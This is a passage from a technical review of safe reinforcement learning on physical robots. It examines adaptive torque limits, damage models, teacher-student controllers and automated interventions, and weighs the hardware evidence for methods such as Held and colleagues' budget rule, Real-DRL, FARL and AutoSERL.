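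$\Delta_2$ follows from the size of the policy update. Held and colleagues train with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that keeps the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a chosen value $\delta$. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence equals $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/2\sigma^2$, so the means can be at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$ apart. Two bell curves that far apart still overlap over most of their area. The part that doesn't overlap is the probability that the new policy acts differently from the old one:

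$$\Delta_2 = 1 - 2\,\Phi\big(-\sqrt{\delta/2}\,\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Held and colleagues again assume that every changed action leads to an unsafe state. Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ cancel out, so $\Delta_2$ depends only on the step size $\delta$. It is 0.056 for $\delta = 0.01$ and 0.126 for $\delta = 0.05$. The assumption of equal standard deviations matters little, because without it Pinsker's inequality still limits the change to 0.158 for $\delta = 0.05$.

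This example uses invented unsafe rates, with settings from the paper's simulated tests. The budget is 0.5, the step size is 0.05, the overall cap is 3 N·m, and the limit may grow by at most 5 per cent per update. The robot was unsafe on 10 per cent of steps, $\Delta_1$ is 0.05 and the current limit is 2 N·m.

| | Both increases predicted | No increase predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate used in the formula | 0.276 | 0.10 |
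| Limit from the formula | 1.8 N·m | 5.0 N·m |
| After the cap of 3 N·m | 1.8 N·m | 3.0 N·m |
| After the 5 per cent limit on growth | 1.8 N·m | 2.1 N·m |
| Expected damage if the unsafe rate does rise to 0.276 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The predictions make the robot reduce its torque enough to stay within the budget even in the predicted worst case, whereas without them it increases its torque and may exceed the budget. They also keep the method cautious throughout training. Because $\Delta_2$ always adds 0.126, a budget of 0.5 never allows more than about 4 N·m, however safe the robot has become. The robot can reach 3 N·m only when the sum of the measured unsafe rate and $\Delta_1$ falls to about 4 per cent.

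The prediction is not cautious about which states the robot will visit. Both increases assume that these will be the same as in the last batch, but new actions lead to new states. If the policy acts differently with probability 0.126 at each step, the chance that at least one action differs within ten steps, or half a second of movement, is up to 74 per cent. The robot may then be in a state that the last batch never reached. Held and colleagues acknowledge the approximation and let the torque limit grow by at most 5 per cent per update to keep the change small. In practice, assuming that every changed action is unsafe probably makes up for much of the error, but the method has no strict guarantee.

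### Tests on a simulated arm

Held and colleagues tested the method on one arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which had to swirl a cup in a horizontal circle while keeping it upright. The policy, a small neural network, learned the task in a simulator and then adapted to a second simulation in which the arm's masses and damping were 10 to 100 times lower. During adaptation it learned from batches of only five ten-second episodes. In both stages, the reward penalized any tilt.

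The torque limit started at 0.1 N·m. Rising by at most 5 per cent per update, it takes at least 70 updates, or almost an hour of movement, to reach 3 N·m. Over five runs with different random seeds, the method kept expected damage below the budget of 0.5. A fixed limit of 3 N·m led to much higher expected damage, especially at the start, when the policy was still poor and the arm could already move forcefully.

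Held and colleagues then tested whether the method needs its predictions. When they removed $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ or both, expected damage exceeded the budget, while the full method stayed within it. They also tried four different budgets, and the torque limit adjusted to each. Expected damage exceeded the budget in some of these trials, which they attribute to chance in small batches. With larger batches, the method kept to the budget in every experiment. On a physical robot, larger batches mean more movement before each correction, so engineers have to choose between a reliable estimate and a quick response.

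"Expected damage" in these tests is the measured unsafe rate multiplied by the torque limit. The results show that the method controls this product, but not that the product matches real damage. The fixed limit of 3 N·m is also an easy baseline to beat on damage. A robot that always stayed at 0.5 N·m would meet the budget no matter how it behaved. Raising the limit is meant to improve task performance, but the published results compare damage and not how well the arm swirled the cup.

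### Swirling a cup of almonds

Friction was much greater on the real PR2 than in the simulator, so Held and colleagues had to start with a torque limit of 1.8 N·m to get the arm moving. They also increased the policy's torques by 30 per cent and halved the variance of its random choices. Expected damage stayed below the budget of 1.3 in all three runs.

The starting limit of 1.8 was above the budget, so the experiment did not meet the paper's starting condition. If every step of the first batch had been unsafe, expected damage would have exceeded the budget by 38 per cent. The robot stayed within the budget because less than 72 per cent of its steps were unsafe. That depended on what it had learned in simulation, not on the method's guarantee. The same problem can arise on any robot with stiff joints, because the smallest torque that moves the arm may already be too large to be safe with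 an untested policy.

The researchers then filled the cup with almonds and let the robot swirl it for 10,000 time steps, or 8.3 minutes. Over five repetitions, the robot dropped an average of 7.8 almonds with the adaptive torque limit and 18.2 with no limit. The difference is statistically significant, and the almond test is the paper's only direct measurement of damage. It is good evidence that limiting torque reduced spills in this task, but it does not show that adapting the limit helped, because Held and colleagues did not test a constant low limit on the almonds.

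### When less torque is not less damage

Held and colleagues assume that damage is proportional to torque. They say that measuring damage at different torques was outside the scope of their paper and that their method works equally well with other relations. The assumption has some physical basis. If a joint starts from rest and pushes with constant torque through a fixed angle, the energy it gives the arm is the torque times the angle. But if it pushes for a fixed time, the speed is proportional to the torque, and the energy is proportional to the square of the torque.

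*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) penalized collisions in proportion to the square of the robot's speed. If damage in the example above grows with the square of torque, and matches the proportional rule at 1 N·m, the limit of 1.8 N·m leads to expected damage of 0.91, almost twice the budget. The correct limit would be 1.35 N·m.

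The relation also depends on the robot. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits for robots that touch people, models the body part that a robot hits as a spring. If no energy is lost, the highest impact speed that keeps the force below a pain threshold $F_{\max}$ is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,m}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $m_R$ and $m_H$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Torque does not appear in this formula. The same torque makes a light arm move faster than a heavy one, so a value of $\alpha$ measured on one arm may be wrong for another. In the simulated tests of Held and colleagues, the arm's mass changed by a factor of at least ten between training and adaptation.

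Low torque can even cause the failure. Holding a 2-kilogram pan half a metre from a joint takes about 10 N·m, so an arm limited to 3 N·m would drop it. The harm then comes from the pan's weight and height, not the motors' force. Each drop would also raise the unsafe rate, so the rule would lower the torque limit and make another drop more likely.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) describes a similar problem with emergency stops. Cutting the power safely stops an ordinary factory machine, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. In the paper's test cell, an alarm therefore signals the robot to stop and keep its balance. This works only as long as the robot's balancing policy does, and Ding and colleagues could not certify that policy under existing safety standards.

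A limit on energy avoids some of these problems. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) lets an arm move fast until contact with a person is possible, and then slows it so that the energy of any impact stays below pain and injury thresholds. *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024) bounds the kinetic energy of a seven-joint arm directly. An arm with such a limit can still use enough torque to hold the pan, because holding it in place takes force but no kinetic energy. Engineers could combine an energy limit with the rule of Held and colleagues, which works with any limit that controls how much damage an unsafe policy can do.

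### Other ways to set the limit during learning

Kahn and colleagues vary the robot's speed from place to place instead of setting a single limit. Fifty neural networks in simulation, or five on the real vehicles, predict from a camera image whether a planned movement will end in a collision. When the networks disagree, the planner raises its risk estimate. For example, if disagreement raises the estimate from the average prediction of 5 per cent to 27 per cent, the robot has to slow to about 43 per cent of its speed to keep the same expected collision cost. As the predictions become more certain, the robot speeds up.

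In simulation, this method balanced safety and speed better than adding a constant margin to every risk estimate. A real quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had far fewer collisions with the method but took longer to approach its target speed. A physical model car had 13 per cent fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 metres per second, but this result comes from only two repetitions. Kahn and colleagues warn that overconfident predictions could still lead to catastrophic failures.

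*Grow Your Limits* (Smith, Cao and Levine, 2023) presents APRL, the method closest to that of Held and colleagues, and uses it to teach a four-legged Unitree Go1 to walk without a simulator. APRL limits how far each joint's target angle may be from a normal standing pose. The allowed range grows a little at every step. A learned model predicts the result of each movement, and if its error is too large, the range shrinks by 10 per cent before growing again. The robot can become more cautious on unfamiliar ground before it falls, whereas the unsafe rate rises only after something has gone wrong. But predictable behaviour is not always safe, because a robot that always falls in the same way may have an accurate model of its own falls.

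After about 80 minutes of training, the robot reached 0.62 metres per second, compared with 0.44 for a robot with a fixed, narrow range of movement. Without restrictions, its movements were too violent for the researchers to collect even a small amount of data. In a simulated version of the task, expanding the range without regard to prediction errors led to too many falls. A safety critic that learned from scratch needed tens of thousands of steps to produce useful estimates, which was too late to prevent the early falls. This supports limiting the size of movements when a robot has no earlier experience from which to train a critic. Smith and colleagues do not claim that APRL prevents all failures, and they note that falls would be a more serious problem for a larger robot.

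Some contact tasks need a faster response than a limit that changes once per batch. In SHaRe-RL, a system for learning to plug in industrial connectors, the force limit depends on the contact force that the robot measures at that moment:

$$F_{\lim} = F_{\max}\big[\alpha_{\min} + (1-\alpha_{\min})\,e^{-|F|/\theta}\big]$$

In *SHaRe-RL*, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) limited their UR3e arm to 30 newtons in free space and chose $\theta$ so that the limit settles at 5 newtons in contact. The minimum share, $\alpha_{\min}$, keeps the limit stable. If $\alpha_{\min}$ were zero, the robot in their idealised model would alternate between pressing with almost 30 newtons and hardly pressing at all. When they commanded the arm to push against a rigid stop with 20 newtons, the measured force settled within 1 newton of the target after 0.3 seconds on average.

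People guiding the arm to collect demonstrations succeeded every time with the adaptive limit, taking 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 90 per cent of attempts and 5.2 seconds with an earlier method that restricts force equally at all times. The adaptive limit can react only after contact begins, so the robot's speed at the first impact needs a separate limit.

*FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a method for assembly tasks, raises its force limit for the opposite reason to Held and colleagues. It trains a policy in simulation with a penalty for exceeding a given force limit. On the real robot, the limit starts at 7.5 newtons and rises by 5 after every attempt that the policy does not recognise as a success. In ten runs with a buckle that needed 15 newtons to snap shut, the robot closed it every time but recognised its success in only eight. Raising the limit makes sense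 when the robot fails because it is too gentle, but if the problem is a crooked buckle, more force may break it.

| Method | What it limits | When the limit rises | When the limit falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held and colleagues | Torque of every joint | The predicted unsafe rate falls | The predicted unsafe rate rises |
| Kahn and colleagues | Speed, through the cost of a collision | The networks confidently predict no collision | They predict a collision or disagree |
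| Smith and colleagues | Range of target joint angles | At every step with accurate predictions | A prediction error is too large |
| Stranghöner and colleagues | Commanded force along each axis | Contact force falls | Contact force rises |
| Noseworthy and colleagues | Contact force, through a penalty in training | The policy does not report success | Not during the search |

Of these methods, only Held and colleagues' bases its limit on a budget for expected damage. The others respond to signals that are easier to measure, but an engineer can't use them to set how much damage is acceptable.

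### Teaching the policy about its limit

A changing limit also makes learning harder, because the same command can have a different effect from one batch to the next. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cutting off torques during simulated training harmed learning because it distorted the connection between the policy's actions and their effects. That project applied torque limits only on the real robot. In Smith and colleagues' simulations, cutting off movements at the edge of the permitted range led to even more falls than using a range that ignored prediction errors, so APRL penalises large movements instead.

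Held and colleagues cut off torques above a limit, but they vary that limit during pre-training and give its current value to the policy as an input. The policy can then learn to move differently under low and high limits, which they found helped it adapt quickly. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) supports this choice. In its tests, a policy that received the force limit as an input changed its movements when the limit changed, while a policy without that input could still complete the task but did not adjust enough to respect a tighter limit.

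Designers can also raise a limit during training simply to make learning easier. In *SATA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gradually increased the torque limits of a simulated four-legged robot, mainly to help it explore early in training. They then ran the finished policy on a real robot. All the learning took place in the simulator, so the rising limit did not protect the physical robot during learning.

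## What have these methods achieved on physical robots?

A robot can run a policy that finished training in a simulator, as the four-legged robot in SATA did, or it can keep learning from its own experience. Only a robot that is still learning has to explore, so a finished policy that stays upright is evidence of safe transfer but not of safe exploration. The PR2 with its torque limit, the surgical robot with Recovery RL and the race car with SOOPER all learned on the hardware, while the robots that tested SPiDR ran finished policies.

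*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of guarded learning on a legged robot. A recovery policy took over when the learner was about to break a safety constraint, and handed back control once it predicted no further violations. The quadruped fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes on hardware. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022), a backup policy also overrode unsafe actions during training, but the training took place in simulation, and the physical quadruped only ran the resulting policies in real rooms.

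### What a physical robot adds

Learning on hardware takes time and wears out parts. The simulated quadruped used to test SQRL took 500,000 steps to adapt to a faster run. At 50 decisions per second, a physical robot would need almost three hours of movement to take that many steps. If its episodes lasted at most 500 steps and 5 per cent of them ended in a fall, somebody would have to pick it up at least 50 times. Motors also heat up, and Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) chose the humanoid in *Robot Trains Robot* partly because its motors can run for more than an hour without overheating.

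A simulator provides every collision and the robot's exact speed immediately, whereas a physical robot has to infer them from slow, noisy sensors. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tracked objects with a camera about five times per second, so an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second would travel 5 centimetres between observations. Some failures are also hard to see. In *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a robot pressed memory modules into a slot, and a module that is almost in place looks much like one that is fully in.

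For these reasons, hardware experiments are usually short, and short experiments can't establish a low failure rate. A robot that completes 20 episodes without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent per episode.

### A robot arm that holds up a humanoid

In the Robot-Trains-Robot system (RTR), the teacher is an industrial arm and the student is ToddlerBot, a 56-centimetre, 3.4-kilogram humanoid. Four elastic ropes connect the arm to the student's shoulders, and a sensor on the arm measures the forces between them. The arm moves with the student horizontally but supports it vertically. The student walks on a treadmill that adjusts its speed to the pull on the ropes and the lean of the student's body. If the student tilts too far or pulls hard to one side, the system stops and the arm lifts it back into its starting position.

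The arm also descends by 2 centimetres over 50,000 steps, so the ropes carry less and less of the student's weight.

The student first trains in 1,000 simulations with different friction, mass and damping, and its policy receives a vector that summarises these properties. On the physical robot, learning changes only this vector, which limits how far the student's behaviour can change. After 20 minutes of learning on the treadmill, the humanoid walked about twice as fast as it had with the policy from the simulator.

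Hu and colleagues compared their schedule with constant support, training each version three times. They then tested every version with the arm at its lowest height and the treadmill at 0.15 metres per second. The vertical force on the arm indicates how much the student still relied on it:

| Training on the robot | Vertical force in the test |
|---|---|
| Support lowered gradually | 1.0 N |
| Constant high support | 2.4 N |
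| Constant low support | 3.2 N |
| No learning on the robot | 3.7 N |

With constant high support, the student's reward rose quickly in training because the student exploited the arm, then dropped sharply when the arm came down for the test. Students trained with soft resets in Frozen Lake had similarly come to depend on help. With constant low support, the student fell often at the start and collected poor data. The experiment is the closest hardware counterpart to CISR's curricula, although people designed the schedule by hand and would have to design a new one for another task.

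A force of 1 newton is only about 3 per cent of the robot's weight, but the ropes were still attached during the test, so the results don't show that the humanoid can walk safely without them. The results cover reward, posture and force, but not how often the student fell. Falls mattered little here because Hu and colleagues chose a robot light enough to train unattended without damaging itself or its surroundings. They suggest a larger industrial arm or an overhead crane for full-size humanoids.

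In another experiment, the humanoid hung from the ropes and learned from scratch in 15 minutes to swing its legs and build up momentum. It learned best when the arm moved in time with the swing for part of the training. The result is evidence that a mechanical teacher can speed up learning, but it doesn't show that one can prevent failures, because a hanging robot can't fall.

### A physics-based teacher near the safety limit

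The teacher in Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, is a conventional controller based on a physical model of the robot. It knows how to keep the robot safe but not how to do the task. The designers define the safe states by a set of limits:

$$\mathbb{S} = \{\, s : -c < C s < c \,\}$$

The matrix $C$ selects the quantities to be limited, such as how far the robot's height and speed are from their targets, and $c$ holds the limits. The student may act only within the tighter limits $\eta c$, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. When the robot reaches these tighter limits, the teacher takes over and steers it back inside them. The buffer is necessary because computation, communication and the motors all add delay, so a teacher that waited until the robot reached the real limits would act too late.

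At each takeover, the teacher picks a target $s^*$ nearer the centre and updates its model from the latest sensor reading. For the error $e = s - s^*$, the model is

$$e_{t+1} = A e_t + B a_t + h(e_t)$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the known dynamics, and $h$ is the model's error. The teacher's action is $a_t = F e_t$. The teacher finds $F$ by solving a set of matrix inequalities, which guarantee that the robot stays within its limits and returns to the student's region. This guarantee holds only if $h$ stays below a known bound.

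To see what this requires, suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's tilt is scaled so that the limits are −1 and 1, and the student may act between −0.6 and 0.6. At 0.6 the teacher takes over and aims for 0.18. If its model were exact, it would halve the remaining distance to 0.18 at each step. The table shows where the tilt settles if the model is wrong by the same amount at every step.

| Model error per step | Tilt settles at | Result |
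|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | The student regains control |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | The student regains control |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | The robot is safe, but the student never regains control |
| 0.45 | Above 1 | The robot breaks its safety limit |

In this example the theorem covers errors of up to about 0.21 per step. The model can therefore be fairly crude, but engineers must know how large its error can get. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee a limit on the error in conditions such as a snow squall. They add a mechanism that estimates the error from recent states and compensates for it, but only after the error has begun to affect the robot.

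The student also learns from the teacher's interventions. The steps on which the teacher was in control are stored in a separate memory from the student's own experience. The nearer the robot is to its limits, the more of each training batch comes from the teacher's memory. For a batch of five and a danger score of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the published rule takes two samples from the teacher's memory, and near the limit it takes all five. This keeps rare dangerous states in the training data, which should reduce forgetting.

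Mao and colleagues tested Real-DRL on a real quadruped. They first trained the student in a simulator to run at 0.6 metres per second, then trained it on the robot to run at 0.35 metres per second, using 20 episodes of 15 seconds each. They compared it with Phy-DRL, an earlier method by an overlapping team, whose policy had trained in a simulator with random delays and friction. Real-DRL kept the robot within its limits, but Phy-DRL did not, even when it continued learning on the robot. With its teacher, the robot also withstood kicks, a side push and a load of about 2 kilograms dropped on its back.

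Mao and colleagues switched off the teacher in the first and twentieth episodes to test whether the student had learned to be safe. In the twentieth, the student stayed safe without it. This is encouraging, but one 15-second episode is weak evidence that the teacher can be removed. The paper presents the hardware results as plotted movements and videos, not as failure counts over repeated runs.

### Predicting failures a few steps ahead

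Li and colleagues took up the approach of Recovery RL, in which a critic predicts danger and a separate policy responds to it. Their method, Failure-Aware Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning (FARL), targets failures that a person has to put right, such as a broken object or one that has rolled out of reach. In place of a critic that returns a single number, FARL uses a learned model of the dynamics to imagine the next $H$ steps under the task policy:

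$$C_H = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \hat{c}_i$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted failure signal at step $i$. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Both the model and the recovery policy stay fixed while the robot learns. Fixing the model is less of a problem than fixing the critic in SQRL, because the model predicts what the current task policy will do, while SQRL's critic predicts what the pre-trained policy would have done. But the model still can't learn about kinds of failure missing from its training data.

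People supply that data by steering the robot by remote control. They demonstrate the task, the failures and the recoveries, which takes 30 to 60 minutes per task in total. A Franka arm then practised three tasks for 50 episodes each:

- pushing an object to a target behind a wall without touching the wall;
- pushing an object while a person moved a decorative flower into the way;
- kicking a ball towards a target on uneven artificial turf without letting it leave the field.

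FARL had 73.1 per cent fewer failures on average than the same learning algorithm without safeguards. For the hardware results, the researchers counted failing steps, so one long failure can count as much as several short ones. They also counted any contact with the wall as damage, although the object behind it was not really fragile.

Li and colleagues also report that FARL raised performance by 11.3 per cent, which matches the average improvement of its policies over their own starting level. By the same calculation, the unprotected algorithm improved by about 15 per cent, from a lower starting level. Its final reward was slightly higher than FARL's on the wall task and lower on the other two. Returns varied widely between episodes, so the experiment does not clearly show that the safeguard helped or hindered learning.

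When Li and colleagues replaced the predictive model with the kind of critic that Recovery RL uses, failed episodes in simulation rose by 14 to 92 per cent, depending on the task, with the largest increase in the ball game. Looking ahead explicitly probably helps most when objects keep moving after the robot has touched them. Even with the full method, about 880 to 3,400 episodes per task ended in failure over a million simulated steps.

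### Automating the person who steps in

Many robots that learn on hardware still have a human guardian. In HIL-SERL, a widely used system for learning manipulation tasks, an operator watches the arm and corrects it by hand whenever it gets into trouble. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replace most of this work with simple geometric rules. Their system, AutoSERL, needs one recorded demonstration of the task and has three safeguards:

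- **Guidance.** A window slides forward along the demonstrated path. If the arm is more than 2 centimetres from every point in the window, the system moves it to within 5 millimetres of the nearest one, unless that would take it backwards.
- **Recovery.** If the arm makes less than 5 millimetres of progress in 20 steps near the object, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
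- **Termination.** Once the arm completes the task with fewer than ten interventions in an episode, the system switches off all help.

The six tasks included inserting plugs, hanging objects on hooks and opening a drawer. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, the arm succeeded in all 50 unaided tests on each task. SERL, the same learning system without interventions, started with 20 demonstrations and succeeded in at most 20 of 50 tests after the same training time. HIL-SERL also succeeded in all 50 tests but took longer to train on the three hanging tasks. For example, learning to hang a spoon took 70 minutes instead of 35.

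The safeguards depend on one another. Without the recovery rule, the arm learned more slowly than with no interventions, because the guidance sometimes led it into places where it got stuck. Without the termination rule, performance on the drawer task peaked and then declined, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to reliance on corrections. But the termination rule withdraws help after a single good episode, which would be too little evidence if a failure could do serious harm.

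AutoSERL avoids obstacles only because the demonstrated path avoids them. If someone put a glass on that path, the guidance could steer the arm into it. The recovery rule detects a lack of progress rather than danger. The comparisons measure success and training time, so they don't show how many collisions the rules prevented. A person still had to label each success.

Deng and colleagues make the focus on progress explicit. They argue that most human corrections in this kind of training deal with robots that are stuck, not robots in danger. Their system estimates the progress $V_t$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates how far recent gains have fallen short of 0.005 per step:

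$$R_t = (1 - V_t) \sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,\big(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

$R_t$ is about 0.023 if progress stalls at 0.2, and negative if progress rises by 0.01 per step. With the published threshold, recovery starts when the predicted $R_t$ reaches zero. The system then searches its memory for a similar situation from an earlier attempt and steers the arm towards a more promising state reached later in that attempt.

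On five tasks with a UR7e arm, people controlled 14.6 per cent of the training steps with Deng and colleagues' system, compared with 34.3 per cent with HIL-SERL. The trained policies succeeded in 88 of 100 tests (20 per task), compared with 81 for HIL-SERL, a difference of only seven tests. A version of FARL needed human control on 24.6 per cent of steps, but Deng and colleagues had replaced FARL's predictive model with an image classifier, so this result is weak evidence about the original method.

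The successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns when to leave the policy in control, steer the arm back to a demonstrated path or run a scripted routine, with a small penalty for either of the last two. It periodically withholds automatic help for a short time to test the policy alone. These periods grow longer after repeated successes and shorter after safety interruptions. Testing the policy this way is a better basis for withdrawing help than the falling takeover rate used in SRATRL. People controlled 0.77 per cent of the steps, and the policies succeeded in 89.7 per cent of tests.

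### How far the results can be compared

| Method | Robot | Learning on the robot | What people contributed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTR | Small humanoid | 20 min of walking, 15 min of swinging | A support schedule for each task | About twice the walking speed of the policy from the simulator |
| Real-DRL | Quadruped | 20 episodes of 15 s | A physical model and safety limits | Stayed within its limits; Phy-DRL did not |
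| FARL | Franka arm | 50 episodes on each of three tasks | 30–60 min of demonstrations per task | 73.1% fewer failures than without safeguards |
| AutoSERL | Franka and UR5 arms | 8–45 min on each of six tasks | One demonstration per task; labels for success | 100% success; SERL at most 40% |
| UniIntervene | UR7e arm | Three runs on each of five tasks | Control of 14.6% of steps | 88% success; HIL-SERL 81% |
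| UniIntervene++ | UR7e arm | Five tasks | Control of 0.77% of steps | 89.7% success; HIL-SERL 83.7% |

The methods in the table can't be ranked, because the tasks differ and only FARL's result is a count of failures. The same measure can also vary between experiments. The two UniIntervene papers come from the same university, use the same type of arm and compare against HIL-SERL on wiping a whiteboard. HIL-SERL's human intervention rate on that task was 30.5 per cent in the first paper and 63.1 per cent in its successor, while its success rate was 85 per cent in both. How often a person intervenes evidently depends on more than the learning method, and possibly on the person.

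Results can also change when another team runs a method. AutoSERL succeeded in every test on its developers' own tasks. *UniIntervene++*, which presents a competing method, tested AutoSERL on mostly different tasks and reports an average success rate of 73.7 per cent, and people had to control the arm for 14.3 per cent of the steps. Neither result is enough to judge how well AutoSERL works in general.

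The share of time a human spends in control is also a poor measure of safety, because it doesn't show how much harm the robot does. An arm that pushes a plug against the wrong part of a socket for ten minutes needs a lot of help but may do no harm, and one that hits somebody once needs only a moment's correction.

The failures in these experiments were mostly mild, such as a light robot losing its balance, a ball leaving the field or an object touching a wall. They are suitable for research because a robot can repeat them with little damage. Serious accidents may have different causes, so a safeguard that prevents three-quarters of mild failures may prevent a much smaller share of serious ones.
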